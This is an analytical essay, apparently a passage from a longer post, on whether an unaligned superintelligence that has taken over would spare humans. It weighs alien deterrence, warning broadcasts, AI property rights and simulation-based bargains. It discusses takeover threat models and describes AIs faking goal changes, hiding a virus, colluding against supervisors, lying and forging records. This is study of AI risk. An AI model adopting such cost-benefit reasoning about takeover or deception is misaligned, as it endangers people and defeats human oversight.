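Nate Soares, who co-developed the Bit Universe model, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent superintelligence would take this loss into account. Burning the biosphere would speed up its thinking, its designs or its probes, so it could reach galaxies that would otherwise have escaped. Soares, working from memory, puts the energy from burning a square metre of the biosphere at about ten times what that area receives from sunlight in a day. If sunlight on Earth were the agent's only other source of energy, burning everything alive would therefore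 put it at most ten days ahead. Ten days would gain it one part in 180 billion of the reachable galaxies, which is more than five billion stars on Ord's lowest count, so an agent with no reason to spare the biosphere would burn it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares should quantify the gain. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He thought the energy in the biosphere mattered much less than the damage that very fast industrial growth would do to the climate. Keeping Earth habitable might delay an AI by "more like a month than a year". On Ord's figures, a month's delay would reduce an AI's resources by one part in 60 billion, which is well within Christiano's range.

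The other reason Soares gives for a superintelligence to kill humans is that they have just built one superintelligence and might build another. He thinks it would be easier to take humans apart than to protect everything against whatever they built next. Another participant in the discussion answered that several superintelligent guards for every human would use few resources compared with the food and energy humans use anyway. But the guards would have to succeed for as long as humans existed.

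*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, accepts that a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing Earth. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth would lose it about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. But the billionaire Bernard Arnault doesn't give you $77.18, which is the same share of his $170 billion.

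This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a sacrifice is worth making just because it is small. It doesn't answer the argument from unknown rivals, which gives a different reason for making it. If Arnault believed there was a one-in-a-million chance that somebody would take his whole fortune unless he sent you $77.18, he would be foolish not to send it.

### A meeting in half a billion years

The presence of neighbours also changes c. An agent that starts late loses territory to them as well as to cosmic expansion. Suppose that it would meet neighbours on every side after 490 million years, that both sides expand at the same speed, and that borders stay where the frontiers meet. A year's delay then moves each border inwards by half the distance the agent covers in a year. Because volume grows with the cube of the radius, the agent loses about 1.5 parts in 490 million of its territory:

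| Delay caused by sparing humans | Share lost with no neighbours | Share lost with neighbours on every side |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 1 in 120 billion |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 4 billion |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 330 million |

In the deterrence condition, d × w × L > c, the weight w is 1 for an agent that doesn't discount the future. If the rival could take everything when they meet, L is also close to 1, because half a billion years is early in the life of such a civilisation. Ord explains that computing becomes far more efficient as the universe cools, so a patient civilisation might do nearly all its computing hundreds of billions of years from now. With a month's delay, restraint is worthwhile if d is greater than about one in 4 billion.

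The best support astronomy offers the argument is that a superintelligence would have to believe very little for it to work. It would be enough to think that the alien civilisations it will meet are very slightly more likely to ruin an agent that had killed its makers than one that hadn't. It needn't think they are likely to care about humans.

Discounting can still defeat the argument. If the agent discounts by only a hundred-thousandth of a percent a year, a meeting in 490 million years has less than 1/10²¹ of the weight of a meeting today. But in the faster of the two scenarios, 1% of meetings happen within six million years, which is enough to keep the average weight above half a percent. At a discount rate of 1% a year, neither the aliens nor the lost galaxies matter to the agent.

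When c is this small, the decision depends on the sign of d, which very slight considerations can reverse. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion while giving up almost nothing. But a remaining risk of one in two billion would still be twice as large as the loss from a month's delay. The agent would also have to guess what its neighbours approve of. All we know about grabby civilisations is that they take everything they can reach, and some may be machines that destroyed their own makers and might not object to another machine doing the same.

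The rival may not insist on living humans either. Soares allows that an AI might plausibly store people's brain-states and sell them to alien trading partners. Scanning everyone and then using the planet might take less time than keeping it habitable, and an agent could regard the scans as sufficient insurance. The aliens and the humans might disagree about whether the scanned people had survived.

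Even in the most favourable case, distant civilisations could deter a superintelligence only for a limited time. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut off our Local Group of 55 galaxies from all the others. No civilisation outside the group could then punish anything that happened inside it, and the smallest stars would still have trillions of years left to burn.

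### Sending a warning

The 2025 proposal to broadcast a warning to aliens is an attempt to raise d. The message would contain the rule that aliens should treat an AI as it had treated its creators, and a warning that Earth may soon produce a dangerous superintelligence. It would also include advice not to run code or build anything described in a message from Earth until listeners had verified who controlled the planet.

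The warning doesn't change d, because if cautious aliens resist every machine from Earth, the superintelligence loses just as much whether or not it has spared humans. The author suggests that the warning would still discourage a takeover, because an AI that expected to expand more slowly would gain less from one. Only the rule gives an AI that has already taken over a reason to keep humans alive.

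The author recommends using existing equipment, such as NASA's Deep Space Network, to send the warning to clusters of Sun-like stars in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away. Nearby aliens probably know about Earth already, and distant ones would have longer to prepare. If the superintelligence's probes travelled at 99% of the speed of light, the warning would reach Andromeda about 25,000 years before they did.

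Critics in the discussion objected that the aliens are far away, that nobody knows which direction they are in, and that signalling them would take an enormous amount of energy. Andromeda is 100,000 times as far away as a star at 25 light years, so the same transmission would be 10 billion times weaker when it arrived. A defender replied that one beam could cover many stars in Andromeda, and that the listeners might have receivers the size of a planetary system.

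The defender's better reply was that the broadcast is really meant for the superintelligence. He compared it to shouting out of an open window that a man in the room is about to kill you, when neither of you knows whether there are police outside. The shout would work on a human attacker because he can't calculate how far it carries. A superintelligence could calculate the strength of the signal at every star along its path, and might conclude that nobody could have heard it.

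It could not be sure of this, however, until a reply had had time to arrive, which for Andromeda means about five million years. The author thinks the wait would make destroying humans less attractive in the short term. If the agent postponed its whole expansion while it waited, it would lose about 0.1% of the reachable galaxies, far more than it would pay to keep humans alive. But it doesn't have to postpone anything except the killing. It can send out its probes and leave Earth alone, and by the time it has an answer, Earth will be a negligible part of what it owns. **Most of the cost of sparing humans falls in the first months or years, so a superintelligence that had been cautious through that period would have little to gain by killing them later.**

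The most damaging objection is that the signal may add nothing. If old civilisations have hidden probes throughout the galaxy, they already know what is happening here and can tell the younger ones. If there are no such civilisations, there may be nobody close enough to receive the signal. It helps only if some listeners wouldn't otherwise have known and would follow a rule proposed by strangers. Since d has to exceed only one in several billion, even this small chance might be enough. But some listeners might resent being told about a danger they could do nothing about, or decide to destroy its source while humans were still living there.

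### Humans as allies against hostile aliens

A 2026 forum post uses hostile aliens differently, to argue that an AI should keep humans as allies. Its first claim is that the current pace of Earth's technological progress affects the chance of surviving a later encounter. The second is that biological and artificial minds have complementary strengths, since machine intelligence may develop along similar lines everywhere, while each planet's biology is the product of its own accidents and would be hard for an enemy to predict. The third is that trust between two kinds of mind grows the longer they live together without destroying each other, so an AI that breaks it can't quickly regain it.

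This argument concerns b, the value of humans as partners, which also appeared in Waser's appeal to diversity. If the chance of a hostile encounter is one in ten, humans need to improve the AI's chance of surviving it by only about one in 400 million to justify a month's delay with neighbours. The argument could therefore hold even if humans would be nearly useless in such a war.

But humans could also harm the AI by siding with the enemy or building a competing machine, and either risk could easily exceed one in 400 million. An AI could also get unpredictability from a source of random numbers, or from minds it designed to be strange. The author expects that biotechnology would have to enhance humans greatly, and says that AI would want "the most advanced biological collaborators", so people as they are now might not qualify. He also calls cooperation the dominant strategy, which in game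 theory means the best choice whatever the other side does. His argument doesn't establish this, because an AI facing humans who planned to replace it might do better by acting first.

The author concedes that his argument doesn't apply to an AI that has no concern for its own preservation and pursues an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. This concession is too broad. By instrumental convergence, a paperclip maker that plans far ahead would have reason to survive an alien attack, because it couldn't make paperclips if it were destroyed. The concession does hold for a system whose goals cover only the next few years, or one whose goal is that paperclips get made, no matter who makes them.

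### Fear as a reason to expand, hide or attack

An agent that fears stronger rivals can also try to become stronger. Some writers on AI describe a version of instrumental convergence, which they call universal instrumental values, in which an agent seizes space and matter early, partly so that aliens can't destroy it. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, found that almost any plausible sighting of another expanding civilisation would mean some limit on the observer's own expansion. An agent that expects such rivals therefore has reason to expand early.

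To see whether this reason outweighs restraint, let e be the amount by which sparing humans would lower the agent's chance of winning a later war. Restraint then pays when

d × w × L > c + e

If strength in a war half a billion years from now depends on territory, a month's delay reduces that strength by one part in 4 billion, and e is likely to be about as small. Competition with distant aliens would make the agent hurry to other galaxies, which would be bad for anyone living there. But it could hurry almost as fast while leaving Earth alone, so d would still only need to exceed about one in 2 billion.

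Fear of unknown, distant rivals has almost no influence on an AI that faces known competitors on Earth. If several powerful AI systems were fighting each other, a lead of a few days might give one of them a far larger share of everything. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes a similar case, in which AIs that can't coordinate compete in an industrial race, and any AI that tried to keep humans alive would lose a substantial fraction of its resources. If sparing humans lowered an agent's chance of winning by 1%, d would have to exceed 1% to justify sparing them, and no reasonable guess about the opinions of distant aliens could be that high.

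Other agents might prefer to hide. According to the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, the universe seems silent because civilisations fear that a stronger one will destroy any that reveals itself. An agent that believes this would see humans as a risk, because they leak radio signals and some of them want to broadcast warnings about the agent to Andromeda. Dhillon's machine would use human activity as cover, but an agent that delayed its visible projects in the way Ord describes wouldn't need cover, and it might find it simplest to silence humans altogether.

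The broadcast proposal offers a reasonable reply to fears of this kind. Earth's atmosphere has shown chemical signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so any society able to harm us almost certainly knows that the planet is inhabited. If this is right, silence would bring the agent little extra safety. The agent might still want to conceal that Earth had produced a superintelligence, and it could do that by controlling human transmitters without killing anyone.

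Striking first is a poor strategy against a distant civilisation that is already expanding. Ord shows that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light is halfway to Earth before anyone here can see it. A weapon aimed at its home planet would arrive when the planet no longer mattered, and would reveal its origin to the survivors. A first strike works against an opponent that is close, confined to one place and not yet able to retaliate. The superintelligence is unlikely to find such aliens, but humans would fit this description until they built a second superintelligence.

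## Future partners who can inspect an agent's record

Besides being left alone, a superintelligence might want to trade with other civilisations, share research with them or join an alliance. It could do so only if they trusted it. The need for trust might affect its behaviour long before it met any of them, and might even change what it wants.

### Rewriting goals to win trust

An agent normally has a reason to keep its final goal. A machine that wants paperclips will refuse to become one that wants thumbtacks, because it judges the change by how many paperclips would result. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) notes an exception like the one Bostrom suggested, in which a machine makes itself want to honour contracts so that others will deal with it.

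*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this exception through a story. An AI that wants only paperclips reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably know this. So it rewrites its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires.

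Later the AI sees that everyone else still has reason to fear it, so it now gives equal weight to paperclips, its programmers and the flourishing of humanity. The programmers may suspect a trick, so it also makes the code that determines its goals easier to read. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is strong enough to do so.

The AI makes the first change because it expects more paperclips as a result. Suppose it has a 10% chance of survival with its original goal, and would devote all its resources to paperclips if it survived. If it changes its goal and the programmers trust it, its chance of survival rises to 90%, but only half its resources go to paperclips. The change raises its expected output from 10% of the maximum to 45%.

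Miller and colleagues give three conditions for an AI to change its own goal. It must expect the change to serve its old goal better, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least partly. An AI that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would probably keep its original goal. The argument therefore counts only against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. It doesn't show that a machine already too strong for humans to threaten would start caring about them.

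Even a weak AI would rather pretend to change. In the example, if the programmers always switch off an AI they catch pretending, pretending is the better choice when it works more than half the time. The AI could also change sincerely but hide a virus that later restores its old goal. In the story, the reformed AI searches itself for such a virus and briefly considers self-destruction in case it has missed one. Its partners would suspect the same thing, so the change would earn it less trust.

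### Agents that can read each other's code

Agents with readable goals could cooperate where others can't. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that read each other's source code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) showed that programs like FairBot can cooperate without identical code and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. They don't need the prospect of another round to cooperate, so a known last round would not make them defect.

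Partial information can help too. Duclaux and Formenti (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, found in experiments with the prisoner's dilemma that more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a model where successful strategies spread. They regard this as a danger, because AIs that cooperate with each other may be colluding against the humans who supervise them. Transparency doesn't always help, though, and *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) includes counterintuitive cases in which programs that can read each other's code both defect.

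None of these programs checks how its opponent has treated anyone else. FairBot would cooperate with a machine that had exterminated its makers if it could prove that the machine would cooperate with FairBot.

### What competition does to goals

Goals that win trust need not be honest. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 1 in a raid and 10 if the castle is destroyed, an honest AI loses 5 on average, while one known to lie loses only 1.

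Other changes of this kind are also useful. An AI that would hate to receive less than $80 of a shared $100 may get $80 from a partner who would get nothing if the AI refused the deal. An AI that visibly hates giving in to blackmail will attract fewer blackmailers, and one whose threats are believable can blackmail others more easily.

The story ends with thousands of superintelligences competing for limited resources. All have the same technology, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and they can't agree to limit the competition. Each can gain a small advantage by giving less weight to its original goal and more to whatever influences the others. Miller compares this to a puzzle he gives his students, in which a wizard offers to save the 70% of a starving city's residents who mutilate themselves most. The residents keep outdoing one another until survival is barely better than death. In the same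 way, the surviving AIs give up nearly everything they originally wanted.

The goals that survive are the ones that help their owners survive among equals. These may include loyalty to allies, but also a desire for revenge or a skill at making threats. Competition may not produce a single type of agent. Suppose aggressive and passive agents dispute 4 units of resources. Two passive agents get 2 each, an aggressive one takes all 4 from a passive one, and two aggressive ones fight and end up with a net loss of 2 each. Neither type can displace the other, and the population settles at half aggressive and half passive.

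Competition could also remove the concern for humanity that the AI acquired earlier. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker that form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maker could have prevented this by accepting only changes to its goals that also counted as improvements under its earlier goals.

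That safeguard would protect paperclips better than people. In the main story, the AI's original goal was to make paperclips, and it added humanity later as one of three items. A further change that produced enough extra paperclips could count as an improvement by all its earlier goals, even if no humans survived.

### An audit of the newcomer's past

Miller and colleagues also suggest that a superintelligence which expects to meet its equals might use its treatment of life on Earth as a signal to them. This would give it a reason for restraint, because mature civilisations would have good reason to investigate a newcomer before trusting it, and might attack it or refuse to deal with it if they found that it had betrayed its creators.

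In terms of the deterrence condition, d is then roughly a product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

d = (they meet) × (a record survives) × (the audit finds the truth) × (the auditors object) × (they impose a penalty)

If each of these is 10%, d is one in 100,000. For an agent that doesn't discount the future and stands to lose everything, that is far more than the one in 4 billion needed to justify a month's delay when neighbours are expanding on every side. If each is 1%, d is one in 10 billion, which isn't enough. The calculation leaves out auditors who would prefer a newcomer that had got rid of its makers. Including them would lower d.

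A superintelligence can edit its own memory and clear away ruins, but it can't retrieve light and radio waves that have already left Earth. Miller and colleagues add that an agent spread across light years would find it harder to coordinate its actions and hide its goals. A missing record might also count against it, because if agents that spared their makers can easily prove it, auditors will suspect those that offer no proof. This requires the auditors to know that the agent had makers. Evidence of human civilisation may be too faint to detect at a great distance, and a machine could claim that its makers died in a war among themselves.

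Living humans would be the most convincing evidence that a superintelligence had spared humanity, but it could forge this evidence by killing everyone, keeping their genetic information, and growing a new population before the auditors arrived. It might have hundreds of millions of years to prepare, and it could teach the new population a false history. The forgery would take very few resources and would avoid the delay that keeping Earth habitable would cause in the first years. To deter the agent, the auditors would need evidence from outside its control.

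A superintelligence could also kill the humans, use the Earth's resources, and then give itself readable goals that any partner would accept. Miller and colleagues observe that an agent able to rewrite itself loses less when it ruins its reputation, because it can later make itself trustworthy. Auditors who can read an agent's present goals have little need for its history. History matters most when minds are hard to read but old records are reliable. However, auditors who fear a hidden virus could have reason to check both the agent's goals and its history.

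Future partners would learn little from a clean record, because sparing humans takes so small a share of a superintelligence's resources that even a treacherous agent would do it if it expected an audit. They could still learn something from a bad record, though, and deterrence requires only that they treat known traitors worse.

Future partners who inspect an AI's record may not care how it treated humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares an AI that takes human property to a farmer who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody concludes from this that the farmer will steal from his neighbours.

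But humans, unlike hens, created the party that overtook them. They began as the stronger party, allowed a machine to grow, and lost everything when it became stronger. A mature civilisation considering whether to share technology with a newcomer is in a similar position, so it could regard betrayal of creators as relevant evidence even if it had no sympathy for them. This is the strongest point in favour of the audit argument, but it applies only to auditors who expect the newcomer to become dangerous to them. Those auditors might also decide that the safest policy is to stop every newcomer, however well it has behaved, in which case d would be zero.

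Punishing an old crime doesn't bring back the victims, and war against an agent that owns many galaxies would use enormous resources. As Miller and colleagues observe, an agent has no reason to carry out a threat that has already failed, unless it has acquired a desire for revenge like the one Omohundro described.

Refusing to trade requires far fewer resources and may protect the auditors from betrayal, but it also does less damage to the superintelligence. If the lost trade is worth only 1% of everything the superintelligence could gain, d has to exceed one in 40 million to justify the month's delay. Other civilisations might also trade with the superintelligence anyway. In the crowded universe of the story, auditors who rejected a useful ally because of an ancient crime would fall behind those who accepted the ally, unless the crime was a good predictor of treachery.

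### Property rights as a precedent

A more immediate reason for restraint could come from other AIs on Earth. An AI that helps to take human property sets a precedent that stronger AIs could later use against it. Assadi defends this idea in full in *The case for AI property rights*. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, roughly a trillion dollars, when they could change the constitution and would win any war. He thinks the main reason is that nobody would feel secure afterwards, so people would stop working and investing.

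Assadi proposes letting AIs with stable goals earn wages and own property, so that they depend on the same system as humans. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* recommends similar rights for a different reason. It argues that under current law humans and AIs would each do best to destroy or disempower the other, and that small, repeated trades could get them out of this prisoner's dilemma. Assadi's version doesn't require AIs to want human labour, because humans could live entirely on what they own.

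Suppose a strong AI owns 100 units of property, a weaker AI owns 10, and humans, who are weaker still, own 1. The strong AI needs the weaker AI's help to rob the humans, and the two AIs would split the proceeds equally.

| Outcome | Strong AI | Middling AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their property | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Only the humans lose theirs | 100.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| The middling AI loses its property later | 111 | 0 | 0 |

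The middling AI gains half a unit by helping, but it could lose everything if the precedent is later used against it. If its property would otherwise be safe, it should refuse when the precedent creates more than about a 4.8% chance of that loss. Its refusal protects the humans only if the strong AI needs its help. A strong AI that can act alone would get to keep the humans' whole unit, but it might still hold back if general insecurity would reduce its own wealth by more than that, or if it expected somebody stronger to appear.

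In AXRP's *48* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, the host Daniel Filan objected to Assadi that AIs still doing useful work could dispossess only those that did none. Assadi replied that every AI may become obsolete while still owning property, so a rule that dispossessed the useless would threaten them all. Filan suggested that AIs might avoid obsolescence because they are easier to upgrade than humans. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, and suggested digital copies of human minds as one way. His first answer is good if AIs expect to be replaced, but an AI that expected endless upgrades would have little to fear from Filan's rule.

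AIs could also draw the line between themselves and humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* argues that they could respect one another's property without respecting ours. They might inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted, while humans couldn't tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. In the table, a firm line between AIs and humans reduces the chance of the last outcome to almost zero, and the middling AI gains by helping.

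Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate so easily, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party to a joint design could hide a back door in it. He also points out that Amazon doesn't rob ice cream sellers, although it is far better organised than they are. He considers the colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was clearly in the conquerors' interest. The settlers arrived suddenly and shared no legal system with the Tasmanians. He therefore expects AIs to be safer if they develop gradually within human institutions, and he gives a sudden explosion in AI software only a 5–10% chance.

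Slavery in the United States is a harder case for Assadi. Enslaved people lived under the same government as their enslavers for generations, and the law protected property while denying them nearly all rights. A society can protect one group's rights and deny another's for a long time if everyone can tell who belongs to which group. Humans and AIs would be easy to tell apart, though digital copies of human minds could make the distinction less clear.

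The strongest AI on Earth might be only middling in the universe as a whole, so it could have reason to consider stronger, unknown rivals. But a stronger civilisation that wanted the AI's property would hardly need a precedent from Earth to take it. Precedents restrain agents that share a set of rules, and rivals that have never met share none unless they can somehow follow common norms without contact.

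A superintelligence might meet a stronger agent much sooner if it built one. Thompson cites Joshua Gans's argument that a paperclip maker may not try to seize everything, because it may be unable to control the AIs it would use to do so. This gives it a reason to limit its expansion even with no aliens nearby, but it could still seize Earth.

### Whether safety and wealth make agents more cooperative

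Vallstrom (2024) offers a different argument about what kind of partners old civilisations are likely to be. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, he argues that evolution makes agents more cooperative as they become safer and richer. In his example, a hunter who happens to find more food than she can use gives some to an unlucky companion, who survives and feeds her when she is unlucky herself. She loses little by sharing, because each extra portion benefits her less than the last. He expects similar pressures to act on advanced AIs.

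The evidence from humans is mixed. Vallstrom cites findings that wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did, and that cooperation among young American adults rose over 61 years. But when experimenters give people a sum to divide with a stranger who can't refuse, people give a smaller share as the sum grows. In some experiments, people are also more willing to lie for larger rewards. These results may fit his theory, since a small sum matters less to its owner. They suggest that generosity depends on how much is at stake compared with what one already has. Earth would be a tiny stake for a superintelligence with many galaxies.

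Vallstrom also simulated a population in which the most cooperative agents got the best partners in a second round. Offers settled at around half of the total, and rose above half when partners added to the proposer's gains. This supports cooperation with useful partners. The unlucky hunter was useful because she would be lucky later, but humans might never have anything to offer a superintelligence. Diminishing returns reduce c, the cost of sparing humans, but also b, the value of anything humans could contribute. Diminishing returns also may not apply to a machine that values every paperclip equally.

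Even very cooperative civilisations might not protect humans. Vallstrom thinks they would probably help another old society that asked, if helping required little of them, but wouldn't intervene in everything that happens in the universe. He says we probably wouldn't blame them for failing to save the dinosaurs or the Neanderthals. They might feel no more obliged to avenge humanity than they did to save either.

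Vallstrom uses his theory to explain why we see no aliens. If extra resources bring old civilisations little benefit, they have no reason to colonise whole galaxies. But the theory then applies best to civilisations that stay at home, while a superintelligence travelling between galaxies would be more likely to meet ones that had kept expanding because more territory was still worth having. Those civilisations may resemble the competitors in Miller's story more than the generous hunter.

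## The possibility of being in a simulation

If a superintelligence's whole world were a computer simulation, whoever ran it could watch everything the agent did, read its code, and reward it or switch it off within a second. The simulator would therefore meet the condition Fox set for instrumental benevolence, which is that others can monitor, punish and reward the agent. A distant civilisation, by contrast, might never learn what the superintelligence had done to its makers, and any response could take millions of years to arrive.

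The horizon objection is therefore weak here. A planner whose horizon ends next Friday can ignore civilisations in Andromeda, but a simulator could act before then. In the deterrence condition, d × w × L > c, the weight w can be close to 1 even for a very impatient agent. Forging a clean record wouldn't help the agent either, because the simulator would have seen the crime. It is still uncertain whether there is a simulator and what it would reward.

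### The simulation argument

Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003. It starts from the idea that a mature civilisation could run detailed simulations of people like its own ancestors, and that the people in them would be conscious. Suppose a fraction f of civilisations at our stage go on to do this, and each of these runs N simulated histories. There are then f × N simulated histories for every real one, and the simulated share of all histories is

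fN/(fN + 1)

If one civilisation in a thousand simulates a million histories, 99.9% of all histories are simulated. People who can't tell which kind they are in should then think theirs is almost certainly simulated.

Bostrom concluded that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations at our stage ever become able to run simulations of people like us, almost none of those that could do so want to, or we are almost certainly in one. This doesn't establish that we live in a simulation, since one of the first two claims could be true instead. A superintelligence could apply the same reasoning to itself. But the argument concerns only how many simulations there are, not what the people running them would want.

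### Nelson's promise and Matolcsi's planets

In 2007 the blogger Rolf Nelson proposed a way to use this uncertainty against a rogue AI. He imagined two futures. In one, humans build a friendly AI in 2040. In the other, they accidentally release an AI whose only goal is to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the Earth into computers to do so.

Nelson's plan was to make a public promise in 2007 that if the friendly AI came, he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI. The copy would have the same goals and observations that the original would have had, and would believe it was about to destroy mankind. If it went ahead, he would shut it down before it finished its calculation. If it rewrote itself to be friendly, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read the promise on the internet couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy. Nelson made a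 second promise, to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best and then behave as though he had made that one.

Bostrom discussed the general idea in his book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. This can work even if nobody runs a simulation, as long as the AI takes the possibility seriously.

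The most detailed version comes from Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He proposes that, if humans do keep control of their AIs and settle much of the universe, they should run many simulations of societies about to build a superintelligence. When an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators check whether it does the following:

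1. It prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise leaves humans unharmed.
2. It rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
3. It does this before it becomes much more intelligent and before it tries to find out whether its world is real.

An AI that passes receives ten planets in the real universe. One that fails can expect at best a server to run on.

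The second and third steps address the problem, common to most forms of the argument from unknown rivals, that the agent may stop being cautious once it learns its true situation. Matolcsi expects the AI to grow more confident that its world is real as it spreads through space, because a simulation on that scale would take a lot of resources. By then, it has already removed its ability to harm humans. A promise wouldn't be enough, because humans would have no way to punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, as *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* points out in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The simulators would check the rewritten code. However, the AI must be able to change its goals reliably. Matolcsi admits that this may be hard and would let the AI take as long as it needs.

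### How large the reward has to be

Let s be the probability that the agent is in a simulation that rewards it for sparing humans, and suppose for now that otherwise its world is real. Sparing humans gains it r in the simulation and loses it c in the real world, both as shares of everything it could gain in the real world. Sparing them pays when

s × r > (1 − s) × c

If s is 0.001 and c is one ten-billionth, then r must be more than 999 times c, or about one ten-millionth. On Ord's figures for the reachable universe, the agent would give up two galaxies in the hope of receiving 2,000.

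An offer of ten planets works if restraint means giving up only one planet and s is greater than one in eleven. Matolcsi accepts that restraint may instead mean delaying expansion, and he estimates that each year of delay would lose the AI at most one hundred-millionth of the reachable resources. Ten planets would be nowhere near enough to make up for that, so he would ask how much a simulated AI expected to lose and then give it considerably more.

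The inequality becomes easier to satisfy if we add simulators who don't care what happens to humans. The AI then has nothing to gain or lose from them, whatever it does. If q is the probability that the world is real, sparing humans pays when

s × r > q × c

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that it is in a simulation whose owners are indifferent. With s still at 0.001, q is about 0.1, and r has to be only about 100 times c. The galaxies it would lose by waiting are worth less to it if they may not be real. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* argues similarly that, for human altruists, the possibility of living in a simulation raises the importance of short-term help relative to the far future.

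This also answers one objection to the proposal. A critic of Matolcsi pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too, enough to convince its younger self that it was unlikely to be in a human-run one. But if nothing in those simulations depends on how the young AI treats humans, they reduce s and q in the same proportion, and the comparison doesn't change. To change the decision, the victorious AI would have to reward its simulated copies for killing humans. Matolcsi replied that it would then have to offer larger rewards than people who are willing to give up far more than one planet to save the Earth.

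### Who pays

Running more simulations raises s, but the simulators have to pay the AI in every simulation where it behaves well. Suppose a fraction p of real civilisations keep control of their AIs, and each of these runs N simulations. The rest lose control. For an AI that has just taken over, the odds of being in a simulation are

s/(1 − s) = pN/(1 − p)

Putting this into the first inequality gives

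N × r > c × (1 − p)/p

The left side is the total that each successful civilisation has to pay. **The number of simulations makes no difference to the total, because a larger number of AIs can each receive a smaller reward.** What matters is how often civilisations succeed. If c is one ten-billionth, and all civilisations have access to about the same resources, the totals are as follows:

| Share of civilisations that keep control | Share of its resources each must pay |
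|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 10% |
| 1 in 10 billion | Everything |

The bargain therefore requires little sacrifice unless success is extraordinarily rare. Soares, whom Matolcsi was answering, thinks it may be. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches in which chance events turn out differently. Soares argued that a person who gives humanity a 20% chance shouldn't infer that humanity survives in 20% of the branches. The person may not know whether the problem is easy or hopeless, and it may be hopeless in nearly every branch. If survival depended on 75 independent quantum events, each with even odds, about one branch in 4 × 10²² would survive. Even if the survivors gave up everything they owned, they could hardly obtain a single star for the losers.

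Matolcsi replied that there is no reason to count only branches that split off today, since civilisations that parted from ours 200 years ago, or that merely resemble it, could also run the simulations. Soares answered that going further back gives the survivors more lost populations to rescue and makes them care less about ours in particular. The first point is weak because the number of survivors grows too, and only the ratio of survivors to lost populations matters. The second is stronger, because people might give up a great deal to save other versions of their own children but very little to save strangers who share some of their distant ancestors.

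Soares also argued that the survivors couldn't work out which civilisations had existed, so they would waste nearly all of what they offered on AIs that nobody ever built. He withdrew this objection after Matolcsi proposed a bet and they discussed its terms. The simulators could wait until real creatures on some planet in their territory were about to release a dangerous AI, and use that AI as their sample. Soares still thought the story amounted to selling humans, or their stored brain-states, to aliens, and he expected the buyers' purposes to be strange more often than kind.

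Successful civilisations might not make the trade that Matolcsi proposes. He admits that it is a bad deal for someone who wants the most total happiness, because it gives up ten planets in one world to save one in another. He would make it anyway, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. A critic objected that nobody can bind their future self, and compared the plan to a child's promise to spend an adult's fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult would probably keep such a promise if it concerned only one hundred-millionth of the fortune.

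The bargain can still work even if the AI thinks there is only a 1% chance that successful civilisations would keep their word. Each would then have to offer a hundred times as much, but if 1% of civilisations succeed, that is still only a millionth of what they own. Not everyone would have to agree, since a few rich enthusiasts could pay for it all.

### Simulators who want something else

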